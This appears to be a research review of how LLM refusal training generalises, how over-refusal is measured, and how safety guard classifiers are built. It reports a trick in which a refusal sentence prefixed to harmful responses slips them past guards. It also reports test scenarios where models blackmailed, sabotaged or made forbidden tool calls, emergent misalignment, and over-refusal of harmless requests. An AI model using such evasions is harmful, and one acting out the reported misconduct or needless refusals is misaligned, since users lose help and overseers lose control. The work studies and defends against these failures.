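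A model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found separate signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Refusal can therefore fail to carry over to a new kind of harm either because the model doesn't recognise the harm or because it recognises it but doesn't refuse.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested whether each kind of harm also has its own signal. For each of 11 kinds, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund and how to claim one's own. They computed a direction from each kind's pairs and a general direction from a mixture of all the kinds. They then removed the part of each kind's direction that lay along the general one. For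 example, if the general direction is (1, 0) and the direction for fraud is (3, 1), the part specific to fraud is (0, 1).

Next, they added each specific part to a model's activity while it read harmless instructions. The parts for hate and adult content often made the model say that a harmless instruction could cause harm. The parts for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, which included fraud and malware, had little or no effect. The ranking was much the same in all three models.

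The effects on refusal varied more between models and did not always match the effects on judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the part specific to hate made the model call harmless instructions harmful more often, by 61 percentage points, but it refused only 1% of them. Adding the part for illegal activity raised the rate of harmful judgements by only 5 points, but the model refused 7% of the instructions. Adding the specific signals can therefore change a model's behaviour, but these results don't measure how much the model relies on those signals when it reads a real request. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their harm directions may include some of the signal for refusal.

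### What the decision to refuse depends on

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether refusal draws on everything a model has learned about right and wrong. Most of the evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released copies from different stages of training. The directions that represent moral content before and after the later stages of training had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical. The refusal directions had a similarity of only 0.16, so the model seems to have acquired most of its refusal mechanism after pretraining.

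Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that OLMo judged differently, and copied part of the model's internal activity from one request to the other. Copying 16 directions of moral content produced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% on refusal. Copying a single direction for harm produced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow sense of harm. However, with so few pairs, the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero.

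In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to depend much more on its moral knowledge than OLMo's do. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B resembled OLMo, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

The request for help talking a confused aunt out of her savings would be a useful test of this difference. It mentions no weapon, drug or threat, so a model that relies on a narrow harm signal might help, even if it would call the plan wrong when asked.

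### New wording and new languages

Refusal can carry over less well to new wording than to new kinds of harm. After training on hate speech, Gemma 3 4B refused 77% of SORRY-Bench but only 33% of a separate collection of harmful requests disguised as innocent ones. The version trained on crime refused 87% of SORRY-Bench and 89% of the disguised requests. The unedited model refused none of the disguised requests, so all five versions improved on them, but by very different amounts.

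A similar problem is whether refusal carries over between languages. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that models use the same refusal signal in different languages. But Aziz and colleagues found that the internal signal for harmful requests is often too weak to trigger refusals in languages such as Khmer and Yoruba.

### From chat to tools

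Refusals in chat don't reliably prevent harmful actions when a model can call tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company. In some runs, a model made a forbidden tool call, such as retrieving patients' records, but refused in its written reply. This happened 219 times even when the model's instructions told it to check that each action was authorised. The study scored the reply written after the tool calls, so in some cases the model may have looked up the records and then declined to share them.

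*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch in seven smaller models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. The models wrote a refusal alongside 34% of their harmful calls. A model can also cause harm without calling the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in about two-thirds of the other cases.

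Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. In four of the five models they tested, activity along the refusal direction was lower when tools were available than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools altogether instead of making a safer call.

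Training on written refusals can reduce harmful tool calls, as it did in three of the seven models in *Before Retrieval Begins*. The training set contained only 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary replies, none of which involved tools. The rate of harmful calls on new requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo. The same training impaired ordinary tool use in the other four models.

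*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Anthropic's models. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 used conversations without tools, which worked well for chat but not for agents. Anthropic later added descriptions of tools to the training conversations without changing the requests. The requests didn't call for the tools, but adding the descriptions substantially reduced misconduct in tests with agents.

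### Teaching the policy or the reasons

A model trained only on examples of refusals has to infer why each request is forbidden. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches the model the written policy. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave a reasoning model the relevant policy and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. They removed the policy from the prompt and trained on the best results, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the policy. A classifier can instead read the policy each time it judges a request.

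Guan and colleagues found that this training carried over to requests in other languages and in encoded text, even when all the safety examples were in plain English. Because these tests kept the kind of harm the same, they don't show whether knowing the policy helps a model handle kinds of harm that its examples leave out.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the value of reasons more directly, but they looked at the model's own misconduct rather than harmful requests from users. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of training. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words.

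| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples are the best evidence of transfer because they differ so much from the tests. In them, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses what to do, without using any tools. Training on these examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations resembling the tests. The model trained on them also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment of misconduct.

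It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. But rewriting an answer can improve its judgement and tone as well as its explanation.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried a simpler version with a formatting rule. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10% of its answers. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 95%.

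That sentence states the rule without giving a reason for it. An irrelevant sentence also had a large effect. When the training answers began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 63% of its answers to other questions. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Experiments that add reasons to training examples should therefore also test adding irrelevant text.

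A model can also learn the principles before it is fine-tuned on any examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specs could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning examples, because the documents had biased each model towards one of the many rules that fit those examples.

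### When bad examples spread

Narrow examples of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

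A learner that followed the size principle would have become increasingly sure that the examples were only about code. The model instead learned something broader, possibly because pretraining had already taught it how malicious characters behave. In another version of the training set, the assistant still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on this version did not cause the same broad misalignment, so the apparent reason for the behaviour affected how far it spread.

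*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified internal features that help explain the effect. The most influential feature was associated with toxic characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour, so the bad examples had probably changed which of its existing behaviours the model used without erasing the others.

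## What keeps refusal from spreading to harmless requests?

Training on violations alone never penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. People tend to interpret a set of violations narrowly, but the usual training objective does not favour narrow interpretations. It makes refusal more likely on the training requests, and on other requests to the extent that the model treats them as similar.

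Harmful requests have a lot in common with harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains the words "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. A model trained to refuse this request can learn to associate those harmless parts with refusal too.

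To measure this effect, Xue and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They also wrote looser paraphrases, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. Then they trained a version of Llama 3 that had stopped refusing requests and tested it on these harmless requests.

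| Harmless requests refused | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, the training objective weighted the harmless examples four times as heavily as the refusals, but the model still refused most of the closest harmless requests. A model trained this way to refuse the plan for the aunt's savings might also refuse to help her open a savings account.

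### Tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use a figure of speech, name a harmless target, or ask about violence in a video game. The remaining types include definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also edited these questions slightly to produce 200 harmful ones, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything.

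The first results are now mainly of historical interest. With Meta's original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without them, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Meta withdrew the instructions after criticism that included an early version of this work. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters.

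Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words, but that may not be the whole explanation. Llama 2 did worst on questions that stated a safe context, fully refusing 24 of the 25, even though its replies usually acknowledged the context that made the question harmless. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, for example, it declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

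*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the XSTest questions. The paper introduces a test with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The researchers also selected about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

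Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the 1,000 hard harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89.

Some of the hard prompts may really be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the final set would still be harmful after the vote. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard set. They say the true share was lower, but choosing the prompts that models refuse most often would tend to select the mislabelled ones. Mining for hard negatives in text retrieval has the same problem.

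*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 categories, about 15,000 of them for training. One model tried to write prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and another judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several models refused it, and human annotators checked the 1,100 test prompts. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, each fully answered fewer than half of the test prompts.

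### A boundary inside one topic

After López-Ávila and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but not other political questions, the model's over-refusal rose sharply on XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding questions.

The researchers generated the training refusals with Qwen itself, instructing it to refuse each harmful prompt and checking the replies with a guard model. The first attempt failed for 8,009 of 40,293 prompts. Discarding these would have removed some of the hardest examples, so they tried again with stronger instructions until only 79 prompts had no refusal.

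Training on these refusals raised the share of manipulative requests that Qwen refused from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three broader tests of harmful requests almost disappeared, but the model also refused 74% of the XSTest questions. The model may have learned something general about harm from the political examples, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything that sounded risky.

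López-Ávila and colleagues' later runs help separate these explanations. The table shows results after 12 passes through the training data. The refusal sets differ slightly between rows, and the dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Training data | Manipulative requests refused | Harmless political counterparts refused | Unsafe answers on broader tests | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
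| None | 9.5% | – | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples | 79.5% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus 5,000 harmless counterparts | 82.8% | 4.6% | 18.2% | 13.2% |

Adding general harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal on XSTest and had little effect on the refusal of manipulative requests. But it also removed about 70% of the improvement on other kinds of harm. Most of the apparent transfer seems to have depended on the model's general tendency to refuse, though the harmless examples could also have weakened some real transfer.

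A model can do well on both measures if its training covers the relevant harms. *ThinkSafe* trained the same Qwen model on general harmful requests. It reports that the model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time on the three broader tests and refused only 1.2% of XSTest questions.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless requests

The harmless counterparts in the last row are permitted neighbours. López-Ávila and colleagues generated them by turning a harmful training prompt into two requests about the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious.

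In a separate experiment, Qwen was trained on 32,405 refusals, with and without 4,986 harmless counterparts, and tested on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Adding the counterparts reduced refusals of the harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it also reduced refusals of the harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do.

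The model may have learned to distinguish questions from writing tasks, which is easier than distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. In both published examples, the harmless request is a factual question and the harmful one is an instruction to write something persuasive. The same procedure generated the training and test pairs, so a model that learned to answer questions and refuse writing tasks could do well on both. A harder test would include harmless writing tasks, such as a neutral summary of a manifesto, and harmful questions, such as how to manipulate voters.

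The counterparts also had only a local effect. As the table shows, they reduced refusals of harmless political requests from 53.0% to 4.6% but left refusals on XSTest at 13.2%. In a DeepSeek model, refusals of the harmless political requests likewise fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while refusals on XSTest rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%.

To reduce over-refusal on topics other than politics, the researchers trained some models on 11,955 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This lowered refusals on XSTest, but the training requests covered 18 types, including all ten in XSTest. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would also answer new types of harmless request.

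All these experiments used more than 32,000 refusals. They compare different kinds of examples, and they don't show how few would be enough.

### A few matched examples or many ordinary ones?

Xue and colleagues tested far fewer permitted neighbours. They made 248 harmless training examples by removing the harmful parts of the harmful requests, and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. They combined each set with the same kind of refusal training. These are the results for the Llama 3 model without refusals.

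| Test | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched set prevented far more over-refusal with about one ninetieth as many examples, though it also led to more harmful answers. Xue and colleagues say their method brings refusals below the baseline level, but the original Llama model refused fewer harmless requests than it did with their method on all five of their tests.

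The results in the middle column are surprisingly bad. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse school maths, so training probably gave the refusals too much weight. A better-balanced mixture might have made the ordinary examples look more useful.

Many developers use both kinds of harmless example. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with 10% of the harmless ones taken from OR-Bench. Gupta and colleagues also used a one-to-one mixture when they trained Llama models on requests mined for difficulty, but all their harmless requests looked suspicious.

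Zhang and colleagues tested their *FalseReject* examples on models with no previous safety training by adding 1,300 of them to 12,000 general training examples. Each example's answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, answers the safe one in detail and explains the concern about the other. They took this approach from *The Art of Saying No* (2024), by Brahman and colleagues, which covers when models should decline.

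After training on these examples, Llama 3 8B gave useful answers to 65% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 45%. On *FalseReject*'s own test, the figure rose from 57% to 99%, but the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts.

A second experiment used reasoning examples for the general part of the training. Without the *FalseReject* examples, Llama handled 33% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests safely. Adding them raised this to 98%, even though every added request was harmless. The added answers explained what would make a request unsafe, which probably taught the model to be cautious.

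The scoring also favours cautious partial answers, because it counts them as successes for harmful and harmless requests alike if they contain nothing unsafe. A model that gave such an answer to every request would get a perfect score on both without distinguishing between them.

### How the wording of a refusal spreads it

Over-refusal also depends on what the training replies say. Most refusals in safety datasets begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the statement, the rationale or both.

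The first experiment combined 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Repeat runs used up to 2,048 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. An answer to a harmless question counts only if it gives the user what they asked for, which excludes partial refusals and evasive replies.

| Training reply to harmful requests | XSTest questions answered, 256 examples | XSTest questions answered, 2,048 | Malicious requests answered, 256 | Malicious requests answered, 2,048 |
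|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 70% | 6% | 0% |

Training on eight times as many examples made the model much less useful and hardly any safer when the examples were all stock statements, but left over-refusal almost unchanged when they were all rationales. Three other models also answered more XSTest questions after training on rationales alone than on stock statements alone, at every training set size, although they answered somewhat fewer as the set grew. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 65% of the questions after training on 256 rationales and 54% after 2,048.

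Kim and Kim describe the models trained on rationales as comparable in safety to the others. This is mostly true, but there were exceptions. With 512 examples, Mistral answered 12% of the malicious requests after training on rationales alone, compared with 2% or 3% after the other kinds of training.

### Why a stock opening does so much damage

Kim and Kim varied the replies further to find out what caused the difference. Each variant used the same 256 harmful requests and the same Llama model.

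| Training reply | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 74% |
| Full rationale | 71% |
| Rationale in general terms | 66% |
| Rationale with the refusal statement at the end | 60% |
| One of 15 different refusal statements, then the rationale | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the rationale | 44% |
| Refusal statement, then the rationale | 39% |

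A single sentence of rationale worked as well as the whole rationale, so length doesn't explain the results. Opening with "Thank you for asking!" spread refusal to harmless requests almost as much as opening with an apology, even though the phrase doesn't refuse anything. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained with this opening thanked the user, warned that plumbing could be dangerous and recommended a professional.

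A likely reason is that the opening appeared only in replies to harmful requests. The model could learn to produce it whenever a request contained an alarming word, and a warning usually followed the opening. A rationale that names the act is harder for the model to produce in reply to a harmless request. A pretrained model can easily produce "counterfeiting money is illegal", but "blowing up a balloon is illegal" conflicts with most of its pretraining text. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with boxed answers, an irrelevant opening sentence also made a trained habit spread.

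Another experiment showed how readily a model learns to associate a stock refusal statement with a word. Kim and Kim chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each of five training sets, they added the statement only to replies to requests containing one of the words, about 51 of the 256. The other replies contained only a rationale. They tested each trained model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

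Averaged over the five words, the model trained on rationales alone answered 75% of the harmless requests. Adding the statements reduced this to 61% for requests with the chosen word and to 72% for requests with the other four. The drop for the other four came from requests about money, where the share answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the statements were attached to a different word. About fifty examples were therefore enough to make a model answer noticeably fewer harmless requests containing a particular word.

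### Judging the answer instead of the request

Another way to limit over-refusal is to give the model options besides complying and refusing, so that a worrying request can still get a useful reply. In the safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model can answer in full, give general information without usable detail, or decline and suggest an alternative.

The reward, helpfulness multiplied by safety, also penalises over-refusal. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question scores 1 for both, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Their rewards are then 1 and 0.1. If the question is harmful, the full answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal still gets 0.1, but one that offers a safe alternative might get 0.5 because it is more helpful. Training on harmless requests therefore reinforces answering them, which training on refusals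 alone can't do.

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The rest of the training and the amount of safety data were the same for both models. They tested each model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt.

Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear. Overall safety changed little for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

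The safe answers also became more helpful. On malicious prompts, their scores rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, the lowest score, and a reply that offers only safety advice scores 2, so much of that gain may come from replacing short refusals with longer ones. The gain was small on clearly harmless prompts, where reducing over-refusal would matter most.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

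OpenAI changed its rules along with the training. Models previously had to refuse anything that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars but may not give instructions. Developers still have to decide where a broad description becomes a usable guide. In safe-completion training, they set that boundary in a written policy, which another model applies when scoring each answer.

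## Can a harmful-content classifier be built from a few labelled cases or a written rule?

Developers can also use a written policy, or a set of labelled cases, to build a guard model.

### Labelling near the boundary

Google needs to find the few advertisements that break its rules, such as clickbait. Less than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so experts who labelled a random sample would spend almost all their time on ads that are plainly acceptable. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google's ads team chooses more useful ads for the experts:

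1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and gives each ad in a large collection a provisional label.
2. A program groups similar ads, handling the two labels separately. Where a group of clickbait overlaps with a group of benign ads, the model is probably confusing them.
3. Within each overlap, the program picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different provisional labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favours those that cover more of the collection.
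4. Experts label the chosen ads. The team uses some of these labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process with the new model.

Like hard-negative mining, this procedure chooses examples that a model confuses. The pairs are only candidate near misses, because the experts may give both ads in a pair the same label.

The team tested two small Gemini models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights, on an easier and a harder classification task. They trained one version of each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers and another on 250 to 450 labels from experts.

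Even experts disagree about some ads, so the team measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ads on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every ad. If an expert labels 95% of ads benign, a model that labels every ad benign will agree with the expert 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0 because chance alone would produce the same agreement.

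| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. The larger model did much better with the expert labels, but still fell well short of the experts. About 40% of the ads in the final expert sets were violations. If the model and the experts each labelled that share of ads as violations, the larger model would have agreed with the experts on 70% of ads in the harder task, up from 63% with crowd labels, and the experts would have agreed with each other on 89%.

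It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing ads near the boundary. The expert sets also had more accurate labels and a much larger share of violations than the crowd-labelled set, where only about 5% of ads were violations. Training on expert labels for randomly chosen ads would have separated these effects. The test ads were selected in the same way as the expert-labelled training ads, which probably favoured the models trained on expert-labelled ads. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

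Expert labels reportedly beat crowd labels reliably only when the experts' agreement with each other is above about 0.8. Ads near the boundary are the hardest to label, and in a set of 250 each wrong label has more influence than in a set of 100,000.

### Updating a guard after one example

A guard also needs updating when people find a new way past it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one example of each new kind of misuse would be enough. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the guard and six known strategies for getting language models to answer harmful requests.

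For each strategy, they gave one successful example to another language model and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing similar requests for other kinds of harmful help. They then fine-tuned the guard on these variants and ordinary harmless requests.

Averaged over the three language models it protected, the guard reduced the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

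The generated variants were responsible for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the guard on the single examples repeated many times, 12% of attempts succeeded across the two tests. When they trained it on all the variants, about 1.3% did. The language model that wrote the variants therefore supplied much of the information about which other requests were of the same kind. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced successful attempts by about 40%, although results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

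Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the examples. These patterns reduced the success of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against altered versions. A pattern that matches particular wording comes close to forbidding only the cases shown.

The guard's false alarms on ordinary requests rose slightly, and by less than with the other four methods tested. But the test probably underestimates the increase. The harmless requests used for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. Automatic filters had also removed inappropriate requests from WildChat, so it probably contained few permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones.

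Recognizing an altered version of a known strategy also requires less generalization than recognizing a new strategy, which would need its own example. The developer could respond only after someone noticed the first successful misuse, so Peng and colleagues consider the approach better suited to harms where a single failure does limited damage. Three of the researchers later helped build Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also learn from variants written by a language model.

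### What a missing combination does

Even a training set with thousands of labelled cases can lack an important combination of features. WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards, contains 21,286 responses to harmful requests. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that 10,651 of these responses were refusals, all labelled "unharmful".

The dataset therefore can't distinguish a rule that treats a response as harmless if it contains nothing harmful from one that treats it as harmless if it includes a refusal. Only the second rule would label as harmless a response that begins "I cannot fulfill your request" and then explains how to talk the aunt out of her savings.

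The gap arises because developers of such datasets often use a safety-trained model to write the harmless responses and a model without safety training to write the harmful ones. The safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests and the other usually complies, so few refusals are labelled harmful. A second dataset, GR-Train, contained 19,750 refusals, of which only 114 were labelled harmful.

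Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned the wrong rule by adding a refusal sentence to the start of each of 282 harmful responses. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." A guard failed on a response if it had flagged the original but passed at least one of the three altered versions. All figures in the table are percentages of the 282 responses.

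| Guard | Training data | Originals flagged | Failures with a refusal added | Failures with a control added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

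WildGuard passed more than half of the responses it had originally flagged. GR-Train contains 114 harmful refusals, fewer than one in 170 of its examples, and these were not enough to prevent the problem in the two guards trained on it.

The effect depended on how completely the sentence expressed a refusal. With WildGuard, "I cannot" caused failures on 4.6% of responses, and the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" on 21.4%. Adding an apology raised this to 37.7%, but "fulfill your request" on its own caused none. WildGuard had therefore learned something about the meaning of a refusal and misapplied it. Feng and colleagues also found this shortcut in guards from Meta and Alibaba whose training data is not public.

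The two guards that resisted it were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added harmless responses that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or offering safer help. With these additions, many harmless responses contain no stock refusal, so a refusal is a less reliable sign that a response is harmless. Adding harmful responses that contain refusals would be a more direct remedy. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data made these two resistant.

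Feng and colleagues tried to repair the guards without retraining them, by suppressing a small number of network components associated with the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

### Generating cases from a list of rules

A developer can write down what is forbidden and what is permitted, then have a language model generate examples of both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* to build guards against help with chemical weapons. Their list of rules, which they call a constitution, forbids acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, but permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

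A language model trained to answer everything writes requests and responses for each category. The researchers expand this set by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known kinds of disguise. They train one classifier to check requests and another to check responses. The response classifier updates its score after each token, so the system can stop a harmful answer before the user sees all of it.

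An early prototype of the classifier was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted categories and used more training data. This version blocked more than 95% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 14% for the language model alone, and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. The disguises in this test were absent from the training data, but the requests all concerned chemical weapons, so the test did not cover new kinds of harm.

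Training on the permitted categories also helped classifiers catch violations. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers were much less effective when trained only on the forbidden categories and a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding examples from the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%.

For example, suppose a guard scores each request and the developer sets a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. If some harmless chemistry questions score 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8, so a violation scoring 0.7 gets through. If training on permitted neighbours lowers the harmless scores to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the violation.

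The researchers also divided the permitted categories into three groups and removed one at a time:

- harmless chemistry
- harmless requests about other subjects
- harmful requests about other subjects, which this particular guard is supposed to ignore

Removing any of the groups made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks responses, and no group was clearly the most important for both. A classifier for chemical weapons has to distinguish requests about them from both ordinary chemistry and other harmful requests, so it needs more than one type of permitted example close to the forbidden category.

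Examples can also be too close to the boundary to label reliably. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to generate more attempts to get past the guard, along with supposedly harmless examples. They didn't use this data for the later classifiers because the harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories.
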